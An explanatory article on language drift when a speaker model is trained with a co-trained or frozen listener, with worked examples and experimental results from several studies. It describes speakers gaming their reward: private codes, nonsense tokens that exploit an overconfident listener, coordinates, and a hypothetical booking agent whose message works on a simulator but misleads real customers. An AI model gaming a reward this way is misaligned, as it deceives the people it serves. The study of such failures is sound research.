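# Frozen listeners and perceptual grounding as checks on speakers trained with a partner

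## What goes wrong when a speaker and its listener are trained together?

Language drift is the movement of a language model's messages away from ordinary human language as the model trains to succeed at a task. It can happen when one model learns to write messages that get a result from another model that is learning at the same time. The two may come to succeed reliably with messages whose meaning only they share, and people who read those messages will misunderstand them or not understand them at all. Researchers described the problem in small bargaining, translation and picture-guessing games in the late 2010s. It is relevant today to dialogue agents, many of which train with simulated customers or clients before they talk to real ones.

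### Speakers, listeners and simulated users

The speaker is a model that learns to produce messages, and the listener is a model that reads and acts on them. The speaker gets a reward when the listener acts correctly. A "partner" can be a listener in a game or a model that plays the user in a conversation. In co-training, both the speaker and its partner learn from the outcome of their exchanges.

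Most of the early experiments used a referential game, which *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces back to the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1969. The speaker sees one item, the target, and sends a message about it. The listener sees the target among other items and has to pick it out using only the message. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used two cartoon scenes from a set of about 10,000 as the items. The listener converted the message and both pictures into lists of numbers and chose the picture whose numbers best matched the message's. The speaker received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The game can also use text. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) had the speaker summarise a passage and scored the speaker by how well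 the listener could answer a question using only the summary.

A user simulator is a model that plays the user while a dialogue agent is trained or tested. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) notes that conversations with real people are expensive to collect, hard to reproduce, and hard to scale to the volume training needs. The simulator answers the agent's questions, supplies missing details and reacts to what the agent has done. At the end, the agent receives a reward based on how well it carried out the task. Unlike a listener in a referential game, which makes one choice, a simulated user can interpret an early message in a way that affects every later turn.

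### Imitation first, then reward

Before a model trains with a partner, it usually learns to imitate human text by predicting each next word, which teaches it grammar and the usual meanings of words. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries things and a reward tells it how well they worked. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) added this second stage in *Deal or No Deal?* because their negotiation model wrote fluent English after imitating 5,808 human bargaining dialogues but compromised too readily. Imitation had taught it how people talk but not how to get a good deal. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the same order, with drift occurring in the second stage. *TRACER* (2026), a method for training user simulators, also begins with real dialogues and then uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations with a fixed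 assistant.

The second stage commonly uses a policy-gradient update. The speaker has a probability for every message it could send in a given situation. It draws one message according to those probabilities, the exchange runs to its end, and a reward comes back. The update then adjusts the speaker's parameters so that the message it sent becomes likelier if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, and a larger reward makes for a larger adjustment. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, write the average update as the expected value of

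$$R \cdot \nabla \log \pi(m),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\pi(m)$ is the probability of sending message $m$ in that situation. Lewis and colleagues also subtract a running average of past rewards, so that a message becomes likelier only if it did better than usual.

The expression does not include the ordinary meaning of $m$, so any message that earns a reward of 1 becomes more likely, whether it is clear or garbled. The speaker keeps using English during this stage only to the extent that English helps it earn the reward or that its habits from the first stage are strong enough to last.

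### Two objects and two words

The problem appears in a small game with two objects, a circle and a square, and a speaker with two words, "circle" and "square". In each round, the speaker sees a randomly chosen target and sends one word, and the listener then picks an object. Both earn 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. In the swapped code, "square" means the circle and "circle" means the square.

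| Speaker's code | Listener's code | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 1 |
| English | Swapped | 0 |
| Swapped | English | 0 |
| "circle" for both objects | Either | 1/2 |

The reward penalises a speaker that uses one word for everything and a pair whose codes do not match, but it is the same for the first two rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the existence of alternatives that are "in some sense equally good" as a thesis common to most theories of convention. Here the two codes are equally good in an exact sense, because they get the same reward. The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the vocabulary. Ten objects and ten words can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, including the English one, and each gets full reward.

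A chance success can push a pair toward the swapped code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) models learning in a game of this size with urns. The speaker has an urn of word balls for each object, and the listener has an urn of object balls for each word. Each acts by drawing a ball and, after a success, adds another of the same kind. Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The target is the circle, the speaker draws "square", and the listener happens to draw the circle from its "square" urn. Both add a ball, which raises the probability of each choice from one half to two thirds, and the next success with the same choices will raise it again.

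Models that have imitated human text do not start with even urns, and this matters for how much the example proves. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker uses the English word for the object it sees, and $q$ the probability that the listener takes the word in its English sense. The chance of success is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Raising $p$ increases this quantity only when $q$ is above one half, and raising $q$ increases it only when $p$ is above one half. If the pair starts at $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.9$, the average update pushes both sides further into English, where they stay. If it starts at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, the speaker favours English but the listener usually gets the word wrong. The swapped word now succeeds 70% of the time, so the speaker moves towards it. The listener moves towards English at half the speed, and the speaker crosses below one half before the listener gets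 there. Both then move towards the swapped code. If the two sides learn at the same rate, the dividing line is $p + q = 1$. Pairs that start above it settle on English and pairs that start below it settle on the swapped code, and both finish with full reward.

Co-training therefore endangers the words that the speaker or the listener had not learned well beforehand, rather than every word. In a real vocabulary, these are presumably rare terms, terms for unfamiliar subjects, and phrases that differ only slightly. The usual way of training the listener adds to the danger because the listener adapts to any change in the speaker's usage. In the co-trained version of Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the listener learned after each round which picture had been the target, and its update made it more likely to connect the message with that picture, whether or not it had guessed right.

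Two agents trained together can settle on a private code that works poorly on new objects, as Kottur and colleagues showed with agents that started with no human language. One agent saw one of 64 possible objects, each with a colour, a style and a shape, and the other had to find out two of those attributes by asking. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a two-symbol code for the whole object. Two different codes stood for the same filled red triangle. The pair earned near-perfect reward in training but succeeded on only 25.6% of objects that combined the attributes in new ways, because they had no codes for those objects. Pairs that start from English can also drift from it. Lewis and colleagues reported that updating both of their negotiating agents led away from human language, and in the translation game in *Countering Language Drift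 via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), the word "punk" came to mean "child".

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three ways a message can go wrong, and each has a counterpart in the game with the circle and the square. In this example, the circle is the target and both shapes are black.

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency and grammar. The speaker sends "circle circle the of pick circle".
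- **Semantic drift** leaves the grammar alone, but the words no longer describe the target in their usual sense. The speaker sends "Pick the square."
- **Pragmatic drift** can occur in a message that is both fluent and true. The speaker sends "Pick the black shape", and the listener has learned to take this as the circle, while a human reader has to guess.

Structural drift is the easiest kind to detect, because a general language model assigns a very low probability to garbled text. Lazaridou and colleagues started from a model that wrote picture captions and tuned it only on reward from a co-trained listener. The average log probability of its messages fell from −8.63 to −442, and one message mostly repeated the word "camping". To detect semantic drift, such as another speaker's use of "tree" for the ground, they used a second model that estimates how probable a message is given the target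 picture.

Training a speaker with its listener can raise their success rate together while people understand the speaker less. Before tuning, the co-trained listener picked the right picture from the captioning model's descriptions in 77% of the harder rounds, and human listeners did so in 78%. After tuning, the co-trained listener was right 82% of the time and people 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Another speaker, which learned from reward alone without any captions, reached 98% with its own listener, but people did no better than chance with it. Training scores rose in both cases, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own.

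A held-out listener reveals this without human volunteers. It is trained separately and never rewards the speaker, so it has had no chance to learn a private code. Lazaridou and colleagues' held-out listener scored 63% with the tuned captioning model, almost the same as people did.

Lazaridou and colleagues also asked whether pragmatic drift could appear alone. They restricted the speaker to choosing among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. When reward changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, the co-trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward also changed the networks through which both models processed pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. The gap came more from the listener's gain than from people's loss, so this is a mild case, but it is still troubling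 because inspecting the sentences would not have revealed a fault. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the sentence had come to stand for something narrower, perhaps a yellow hat or the brightness of the picture.

The experiments are small and old. The speaker was a one-layer recurrent network, so its percentages are weak evidence of how quickly a large model would drift today. But the incentive to drift comes from the reward, not the size of the network, so a large model would have it too. For example, a booking agent might train with a simulated customer that has learned to pay when the agent writes "Your seat is confirmed". The bookings would go through in training, with a success rate near 100%, but a real customer who read the same words would think the booking was finished,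 close the window without paying, and lose the seat.

Co-training still has advantages, and developers continue to use it. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) updates a coaching agent and its simulated client together so that the client becomes more resistant and ambivalent as the coach improves. This setup is adversarial, unlike the cooperative games above, but in both cases the agent learns to talk to a partner that keeps changing.

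### A fixed partner, or a test of the message

One remedy is to freeze the partner, keeping its parameters unchanged while the speaker learns, as Phan and colleagues do with their user simulator. Stöpler and colleagues expect a frozen listener to prevent most semantic drift because it cannot adapt to the speaker's innovations. But it also keeps its mistakes, and the speaker can learn to exploit them. *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021) attributes this to poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. An overconfident listener picks an object with near certainty even when the message is unfamiliar, and the speaker is rewarded.

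The other remedy adds an independently trained grounding model, which scores whether the message fits an image or a recorded state of the environment. Rewarding the listener's choice checks only the outcome of the exchange, whereas the grounding model checks the message itself. It would give a low score to "Pick the square" when the target is a circle. It is much less able to catch the problem with "Mike has a hat", because that sentence was true of the target picture.

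## Does freezing the listener keep words in their usual sense?

A frozen listener cannot adapt to the speaker, so the two cannot develop a private code together. The speaker has to use words as the listener learned them from human descriptions, which should keep words in their usual sense wherever the listener knows that sense well. But in a direct comparison by Lazaridou and colleagues, people understood speakers trained with a frozen listener only slightly better than speakers trained jointly with their listener, and the margin could be chance. Protecting the speaker's own language model from the reward made a much larger difference.

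### How a speaker learns from a fixed listener

In *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, White, Mu and Goodman (2020) trained a speaker this way on games with three pictures.

1. Researchers train a listener on pictures and descriptions of them until it can pick out the picture that a description fits.
2. They fix the listener's parameters.
3. The speaker sees the pictures, is told which one is the target, and produces a message $u$.
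4. The listener reads $u$ and gives each picture a probability. The probability of the target, $L(t \mid u)$, determines the speaker's reward.
5. An update changes the speaker so that messages with a high $L(t \mid u)$ become likelier. Steps 3 to 5 repeat with new pictures, and the listener stays as it was.

This listener also turns pictures and messages into lists of numbers, written $f(i)$ for picture $i$ and $g(u)$ for message $u$. The better the two lists match, the larger their dot product, and the listener converts these products into probabilities that add up to 1:

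$$L(t \mid u) = \frac{\exp\left(f(i_t) \cdot g(u)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(f(i_j) \cdot g(u)\right)}.$$

In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) train the speaker to minimize the loss $-\log L(t \mid u)$, where $L(t \mid u)$ is the probability the listener gives the target $t$ after receiving the message $u$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 2.3 when it is 0.1, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so the speaker has most to gain from abandoning messages that make the listener confident in the wrong picture.

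Other experiments reward only the listener's final choice. This gives the speaker less to learn from, because a message that makes the target 51% likely gets the same reward as one that makes it 99% likely. The difference mattered in one of White and colleagues' games, in which speakers described colour patches. Their main speaker received an error signal that passed back through the frozen listener to each word, and learned the game well. Another speaker received only a 1 or a 0 from the same listener and did not learn the game at all.

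White and colleagues split their data into thirds so they could evaluate the speaker with held-out listeners. They used one third to train the speaker and its listener, another to train a listener for deciding when to stop training, and the last to train the listeners used for the final score.

### The two-word game with a listener that does not change

Suppose the listener in the game with the circle and the square has learned English well enough to take each word in its English sense with probability 0.9, and its parameters are then frozen. When the target is the circle, the speaker earns an average reward of 0.9 for saying "circle" and 0.1 for saying "square". The English code therefore has an average reward of 0.9, and the swapped code has 0.1. If the speaker and listener were trained together, they could earn 1 with either code.

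If the speaker uses the English word with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

This rises with $p$ at the same rate wherever the speaker starts. Under co-training, the outcome depended on whether $p + q$ was above or below 1, where $q$ is the probability that the listener takes a word in its English sense. For example, a speaker that begins at $p = 0.05$ nearly always uses the wrong word. If it is co-trained with a listener that begins at $q = 0.9$, $p + q$ starts at 0.95, just below 1. The listener abandons English slightly faster than the speaker learns it, and both end up with the swapped code. If the listener is instead frozen at $q = 0.9$, the speaker learns English.

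Freezing can also do harm. If a fluent speaker has $p = 0.95$ and a poor listener has $q = 0.3$, co-training would lead the listener to learn English from the speaker, because $p + q > 1$. Freezing the listener instead gives the speaker a reward of 0.3 for the English code and 0.7 for the swapped one, so the speaker unlearns its English. The frozen partner should therefore be the one that knows the language better, and it has to know every word the speaker will need.

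Training scores can even rank the two methods in the wrong order. The speaker with the good frozen listener scores at most 0.9, while the co-trained pair that settled on the swapped code scores 1.

### The literal listener

Linguists and psychologists have used a fixed listener for a different purpose, in Rational Speech Act models of how people choose their words. In these models the speaker considers how a literal listener, $L_0$, who takes words at face value, would understand each possible message. It prefers messages that would lead this listener to the target, and it avoids long ones. White and colleagues write the speaker's probability of choosing $u$ as

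$$S(u) \propto \exp\left(\log L_0(t \mid u) - C(u)\right),$$

where $C(u)$ is the cost of the message, here a penalty for length. If both words cost the same, the speaker says "circle" for the circle with probability $0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9$. Wang and colleagues point out that Rational Speech Act models use this formula to define how a speaker behaves, whereas their own work uses the same idea as a goal for training. Training pushes the speaker further, towards saying "circle" every time, because that gives the lowest loss.

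A literal listener can teach a speaker to take the context into account without changing what any word means. Suppose the target is a red square, shown beside a red circle and a blue square. A perfect literal listener gives the target a probability of one half if it hears only "red" or only "square", and 1 if it hears "red square", so the speaker is rewarded for adding the second word. A speaker and listener trained together could get the same reward by using "red" on its own to mean the red square, which is pragmatic drift.

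White and colleagues' speaker gave both colour and shape when the game needed both, and tended to leave out whichever was not needed. In the colour game, where people had written the descriptions used for training, held-out listeners picked the right patch from its messages 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a speaker that described the target and ignored the other patches.

The speaker's 94% was higher than the score for descriptions people had written for the same game, probably because its messages suited neural listeners better than human language did. It does not show that people would have found the messages clearer. White and colleagues also measured how probable each word was under a language model trained on the human descriptions, and the speaker's words were less probable than those of speakers trained to imitate people. They call this language drift, and it happened although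 the listener never changed. The measure can also count harmless changes as drift. In the shapes game, the speaker said "blue" where its training data always had "blue shape", so a clear message was rated very improbable.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the shapes game with the same 15-word vocabulary, the speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with its own listener and 80% with a held-out one, where guessing would succeed in 33%. About 10 percentage points of its success thus seem to have depended on the particular listener, even though it could use only ordinary words. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, the speaker found nonsense messages that worked with its own listener but meant nothing to others.

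### The picture game with human judges

The studies by White and by Wang used models to judge the speakers. Lazaridou and colleagues used human judges, and trained the same kinds of speaker with both a co-trained and a frozen listener. Their picture game had 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs, and the pictures in the difficult pairs were more alike.

The frozen listener learned to find each target picture from a caption written by a person. From the target's captions, a simple rule chose the one that shared the fewest words with the captions of the other picture. The listener then stayed fixed and supplied the speaker's reward. To see how well the game could be played in English, the researchers also had people choose among the human captions. When the person choosing could see both pictures, the human listener was right in 97% of 50 difficult rounds, compared with 81% when the caption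 was chosen at random.

The researchers did not retrain the speaker that had learned without any English, whose messages meant nothing to people. They retrained four others with the frozen listener, all of which started from a model that wrote captions:

- A fine-tuned speaker, whose captioning model changed in response to the reward. A penalty grew as its word probabilities moved away from where they had started.
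- A multi-task speaker, which went on learning from human captions while it learned from the reward, with the captions given a tenth of the weight.
- A product-of-experts reranker, which left the captioning model untouched. The model proposed 20 captions, and a small scoring network learned from the reward which one to send.
- A noisy-channel reranker, which also chose among 20 proposals. It estimated how likely each caption was to lead a listener to the target and combined this with how probable the caption was in the first place.

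The table gives the share of difficult rounds in which the listener picked the right picture.

| Speaker | Co-trained listener | People, after co-training | Frozen listener | People, after frozen training | Change for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | 79% | 69% | 81% | 75% | +6 points |
| Multi-task | 94% | 71% | 80% | 68% | −3 points |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% | 93% | 86% | +5 points |
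| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% | 88% | 87% | +1 point |

People understood three of the four speakers better after frozen training and one worse. The average gain is a little over 2 points. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the frozen listener helps the weaker models, but it helped only one of the two.

Differences of this size could come from chance. The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each co-trained speaker. They do not give a number for the frozen runs, so the following estimate assumes that it was the same. The standard error of a success rate $s$ measured on $n$ judgements is

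$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}},$$

which comes to about 2.2 points for a rate of 75%. A difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 95% range extends roughly 5 to 6 points either way. All four changes are compatible with no effect, although the gains of 6 and 5 points are at the edge. The average gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a range from slightly below zero to about 5. This treats every judgement as independent and ignores how much a speaker would vary if the researchers trained it again, so the true uncertainty is larger.

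The real benefit of freezing may, however, be somewhat larger than 2 points. The researchers retrained the versions that had done best after co-training, and a version picked for its high score has probably had some luck, which would make the co-trained results look a little too good.

Freezing had a more consistent effect on the gap between the listener's score and people's, which Lazaridou and colleagues use as a rough measure of pragmatic drift. The gap fell from 23 points to 12 for the multi-task speaker, from 10 to 6 for the fine-tuned speaker, and from 11 to 7 for the product-of-experts reranker. The noisy-channel reranker had almost no gap with or without freezing. In the multi-task case, the gap narrowed because the listener's score fell, while people understood the speaker no better than before.

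Which part of the speaker the reward could change mattered much more than the kind of listener. With either kind, people understood the two rerankers about 14 points better than the other two speakers. The multi-task speaker trained with a frozen listener scored 68% with people, clearly worse than the 78% scored by the captioning model with no reward training. Reward training could lead the rerankers to choose a misleading caption, but it could not damage their grammar, because the model that wrote the sentences never changed. However, a reranker cannot send a good message that the captioning model fails to propose.

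### What the fixed listener says about people

The fixed listener was also the held-out listener used to score the co-trained speakers. Its scores were higher for messages that people understood than for messages they did not, and a statistical test showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

For the nine speakers that had learned from captions, with or without a reward, the fixed listener's success rate differed from people's by about 2 points on average, while the co-trained listeners' rates differed by about 11.

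The frozen listener became a less reliable judge once it supplied the reward. When it only judged the four speakers in the table, it overestimated people's success by an average of 1.5 points. After they had trained on its reward, it overestimated people's success by 6.5 points. The speakers had presumably learned some messages that worked on this listener but not on people. So a developer who rewards the speaker with one frozen listener still needs another listener, or people, to judge the result.

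### A questioner that stops learning

The idea of freezing one side of a conversation is older than these games. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) trained two bots to talk about a photograph. The answering bot could see it, while the questioning bot had only a one-sentence caption. After each of ten questions and answers, the questioner predicted a list of numbers representing the hidden photograph, and both bots received a reward based on how much closer the prediction had moved to the correct list. Here the answering bot is the speaker and the questioner is its partner.

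Both bots first learned from human conversations about 68,000 photographs, with ten questions and answers for each. The researchers then applied the reward to only the last round of each conversation, and extended it by one round with each pass through the data. In the Frozen-Q variant, the questioner kept the way of asking it had learned from the human data, and only the answering bot learned to talk differently. But the small network that turned the conversation into a prediction kept learning, so the partner was only partly frozen and could still adapt to a change in what the answers meant. This makes Frozen-Q a weaker test of freezing than the picture game.

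Das and colleagues tested the pairs on about 9,500 new photographs. The fully co-trained pair identified the hidden photograph better than every variant with a frozen part, and the researchers reported an improvement of over 3% in percentile rank after ten rounds. The co-trained questioner had learned to ask questions that its partner was good at answering, which a frozen questioner cannot do.

Another test measured how closely the answering bot matched people. For each question, the bot ranked 100 possible answers, one of which a person had given. Training on the reward brought only minor improvements. Das and colleagues suggest that an answer can be correct and informative without being the one a person chose. They then trained a version of Frozen-Q that also kept learning from human answers, with the reward weighted ten times as heavily. This version matched people better than any other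 and moved the human answer up the ranking by 0.7 places on average, a gain of 3% over the best earlier result. The study did not give a co-trained pair the same continued supervision, so it cannot show whether the gain came from the frozen questioner or from the human answers. The human answers seem the more likely cause, since Frozen-Q without them was not notably better than the other versions.

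Das and colleagues tested a pair of bots with people, but the two were co-trained. Participants read a conversation between the bots and ranked their five best guesses among 16 photographs. The right photograph's average rank was 3.70 when the bots had learned only from human conversations and 2.73 after they were co-trained on the reward. The average of 1/rank, which gives more weight to first places, rose from 0.518 to 0.622. The researchers conclude that the bots' language had not moved away from English.

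So co-training does not always lead to drift. The bots had learned from 680,000 human questions and answers, and the reward took over only gradually, so both probably started well within the range of starting points from which the two-word game settles on English. Nobody in the study read conversations from the frozen variants. People might have understood those even better, or found them less useful because the questions were worse.

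### A language model with a fluent listener

The speakers in these studies were small recurrent networks, whereas Stöpler and colleagues used T5-small, a pretrained language model with 60 million parameters. The frozen listener in their summary game was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the words of UnifiedQA's answer matched the correct answer.

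The researchers first checked whether such a reward could teach grammar by giving the listener damaged passages. Scrambling the word order or removing stretches of text made its answers worse, and more damage made them worse still. But removing all the small function words, such as "the" and "of", made little difference, so the reward gave the speaker only a weak reason to keep them.

This weakness showed up when the speaker had to be brief. The researchers combined the reward $R$ with a penalty for length:

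$$(1-\lambda)R - \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|},$$

where $|s|$ is the length of the summary, $|c|$ is the length of the passage, and $\lambda$ sets how much brevity counts. At $\lambda = 0.5$, cutting the summary by a fifth of the passage's length pays off as long as the reward drops by less than 0.2. Dropping function words is a cheap way to do this, and the speaker's summaries became telegraphic. They lost grammar while the listener stayed the same, which is structural drift. The researchers also tried a penalty for text that the listener found improbable. This kept the summaries much closer to normal English, because a listener trained on normal text finds telegraphic sentences improbable.

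Without a penalty, the speaker's reward rose, but its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% and became more similar to the passage. Copying keeps every word in its usual sense without requiring the speaker to know what any of them means. None of the versions improved on either of two grammar tests. This is weak evidence about what the reward could achieve with more training, because the speaker trained for only 240 steps and scored near chance on one of the tests from the start.

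Stöpler and colleagues also tried a speaker that started with much less language training. It had learned to predict words in a 70-million-token text sample, and they alternated this training with the summarisation game. In four runs the reward never rose, and the speaker's output soon turned into nonsense. The frozen listener handled English well, but the speaker succeeded too rarely to learn from it.

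### Tests with recent vision models

The strongest evidence from human listeners comes from *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, in which Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to describe one marked object in a photograph. The listener, a frozen copy of the same model, read the description and pointed at a spot. The speaker received a reward if the spot fell on the object and a penalty for moving far from its original way of writing, much like the penalty in Lazaridou and colleagues' fine-tuned speaker.

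The human test used 800 objects from four collections of photographs. Three people heard each description and clicked where they thought the object was, and the description succeeded if at least two of them were right. The success rate rose from 75.2% before the speaker was trained to 86.0% after, an increase far larger than sampling error for 800 objects. It also rose from 45.7% to 61.9% with a held-out listener, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

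Training made the speaker's descriptions clearer to people but no more like the ones people write. Their average length grew from 15.4 words to 18.1, whereas people's descriptions averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time. The reward did not favor short descriptions. When the researchers added a small penalty for each word, the average length in the test with Qwen fell from 19.7 words to 9.5, and the success rate hardly changed.

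Wright and Suhr also tried other ways of turning the listener's behaviour into a reward, and some of these worked less well for people. In these versions the listener pointed after every word, to show when it found the object. The gaze listener in the table is a different frozen model, which they trained on recordings of where people looked as they listened to a description.

| Speaker | Held-out model | People | Words per message |
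|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Reward for the final choice | 61.9% | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Reward for each step closer to the object | 52.1% | 73.9% | 4.4 |
| Reward only for words up to the first correct point | 46.2% | 66.8% | 2.0 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reached the object | 51.8% | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Human descriptions | 89.0% | 92.5% | 3.4 |

After training, the speaker rewarded for each step closer to the object did better than before with the held-out model, but no better with people. The speaker rewarded only up to the first correct point did about as well as before with the held-out model, but its success with people fell by more than 8 points. Testing with a held-out listener therefore detects private codes between a speaker and one listener, but it can miss messages that models in general handle better than people do, which may include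 two-word messages.

The penalty for moving away from the original model was necessary. Wright and Suhr removed it from one of the speakers trained with the gaze listener. Late in training, this speaker earned more reward than the version with the penalty, but its messages shrank to one or two word pieces and it did worse in the final evaluation. The listener was frozen in both runs, so freezing it was not enough to prevent this.

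The study has no co-trained listener, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depends on freezing. But a frozen listener may be less useful than a small number of human examples. The researchers trained the original speaker to imitate fewer than a hundred human descriptions, 1% of a set of about 8,800. With the held-out model, it succeeded 60.3% of the time, close to the 61.9% of the best speaker trained on reward, and it used about 3 words instead of 20. Two of the four test collections come from the same source as these descriptions, which favours imitation. The speaker's success rate fell when the researchers trained it further with rewards from the gaze listener.

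The gains also varied with the speaker. With the same reward for the final choice, the held-out model's success rose from 28.3% to 53.0% when the speaker was LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, and from 31.8% to 42.9% when it was the smaller PaliGemma. Wright and Suhr kept the settings they had chosen for Molmo, and they attributed the uneven results to this and to differences between the models.

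The choice of listener also matters because Molmo's makers trained it to find objects from their numerical coordinates, which people looking at a photograph cannot do. A speaker could earn the full reward from a frozen Molmo listener by sending coordinates. The numbers would be accurate and the listener would interpret them correctly, but a person would not know where to click.

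## What drift does a frozen listener still permit?

Freezing the listener does not stop the speaker from adapting to the listener's mistakes. The speaker may find words that mean nothing to anyone else but raise its reward because this listener misreads them. It may also use ordinary, fluent English but learn tactics that work only because the listener reacts differently from a person, such as repeating a demand to a simulated customer that always gives in eventually. Either way, the training reward can go up while the speaker gets worse at dealing with people.

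### A word the listener has never seen

In the game with the circle and the square, the frozen listener takes each English word in its usual sense with probability 0.9. Suppose the speaker can also send a third word, "plim", which never appeared in the listener's training. The listener can't answer "I don't know". If its vector for "plim" happens to have a dot product with the circle's vector that is 4.6 higher than with the square's, the listener picks the circle with probability 0.99.

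When the target is the circle, the speaker now earns an average of 0.9 for "circle" and 0.99 for "plim". If it sends "plim" with probability $r$ and "circle" otherwise, its average reward is

$$0.9(1-r) + 0.99r = 0.9 + 0.09r,$$

which rises with $r$, so training leads the speaker to abandon "circle". It keeps "square" for the square, because "plim" would succeed there only 1% of the time. The speaker's average score over both targets goes up from 0.9 to 0.945. A person who knows English would have understood the old messages every time, but has to guess at "plim", so the speaker's success with people falls from 100% to 75%.

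The speaker can only learn this if it tries "plim". Under policy gradient, the average push towards the new word is proportional to $r(1-r)$. At $r = 0.001$, this is about 250 times weaker than at $r = 0.5$, so a speaker with strong English habits may not find the word during a short training run. The word is much easier to find if the error signal passes back through the listener to each word, because the signal includes how much "plim" would raise the listener's probability for the circle, even if the speaker has hardly ever sent it.

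The listener here is poorly calibrated. "Plim" has no meaning, so a calibrated listener would give each object a probability of 0.5. The speaker would then earn 0.5 for "plim" and 0.9 for "circle", and would keep the English word.

Averaging several listeners can come close to this. Suppose that ten separately trained listeners each assign any unseen word to a random object with 0.99 confidence. If five take "plim" as the circle and five as the square, the average is 0.5. An unseen word beats "circle" only if all ten listeners take it as the circle, which happens for one unseen word in 1,024, compared with one in two for a single listener. With thirty listeners, at least 28 have to agree, which happens for about one word in 2.3 million.

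Real listeners would give less protection than this. They learn from similar data, so they may misread some words in the same way. A speaker that can combine words also has many more messages to search through.

### Fifteen words or 51,000

Wang and colleagues found this problem when they enlarged the vocabulary in the shapes game, where a random guess among the three pictures is right a third of the time. The pictures came from ShapeWorld, a set of artificial images with captions. They first trained listeners on 15,000 games with true captions, until each was right at least 92% of the time on both familiar and new games. They then trained the speakers on other games. A speaker could send up to ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

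The captions used only 15 different tokens, and one group of speakers was limited to these. Another group had the full vocabulary of the language model GPT-2, about 51,000 tokens, because the researchers hoped to use GPT-2 as a speaker later. Almost none of those tokens had appeared in the listener's training, so nearly all of them were potential "plims". The table gives averages over ten training runs.

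| Speaker's vocabulary | Own listener, familiar games | Own listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens that belong to the shapes vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

The large-vocabulary speaker did slightly better than the 15-token speaker on new games with its own listener, but no better than chance with other listeners. Only one token in a hundred related to shapes or colours. Testing the speaker on new pictures with the same listener would not have revealed the problem, because it had learned a code that worked on any picture as long as that listener read it.

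The larger vocabulary gives the speaker far more possible messages. Ten tokens from a set of 15 make about $6 \times 10^{11}$ messages, and ten from a set of 51,000 make about $10^{47}$. The small vocabulary also contained only words that the listener had learned from true captions. So White and colleagues' earlier success in this game depended partly on a vocabulary that left the speaker almost no room for nonsense.

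### Is overconfidence really the cause?

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how uncertain the listeners were. Their measure was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j L(j \mid u) \log L(j \mid u),$$

where $L(j \mid u)$ is again the listener's probability for picture $j$ after the message $u$. With three pictures, and natural logarithms, entropy is at most about 1.10, when the listener gives each picture a third. It is about 0.11 when the listener gives one picture 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, and 0 when it is certain.

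The researchers measured listener entropy on true captions, on messages with about half their tokens from the shapes vocabulary, and on messages with none. An ideal listener would be certain about the captions and as uncertain as possible about the messages with no shapes vocabulary. The single frozen listener was almost as certain about those messages as about the captions.

Wang and colleagues compared this listener with two kinds of listener population. The first was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of listeners trained separately from different starting points and on different data. The second used dropout, which needs less computation. It averages one listener's probabilities over many readings of the message, with a random tenth of the listener's units switched off each time. The ensemble was much more uncertain about the nonsense and came closer to the ideal. Dropout made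 no difference, even with 20% or 30% of the units switched off, probably because all the readings come from the same trained network and repeat its errors, whereas separately trained listeners make different ones.

This comparison probably favours the ensemble. The nonsense came from a speaker trained with a single listener, and that training had selected for messages that make such a listener confident. Nobody had searched for messages that would fool the ensemble. The results show that the speaker can find the single listener's confident errors, but not how that listener treats nonsense in general. Random strings of tokens would have tested that better.

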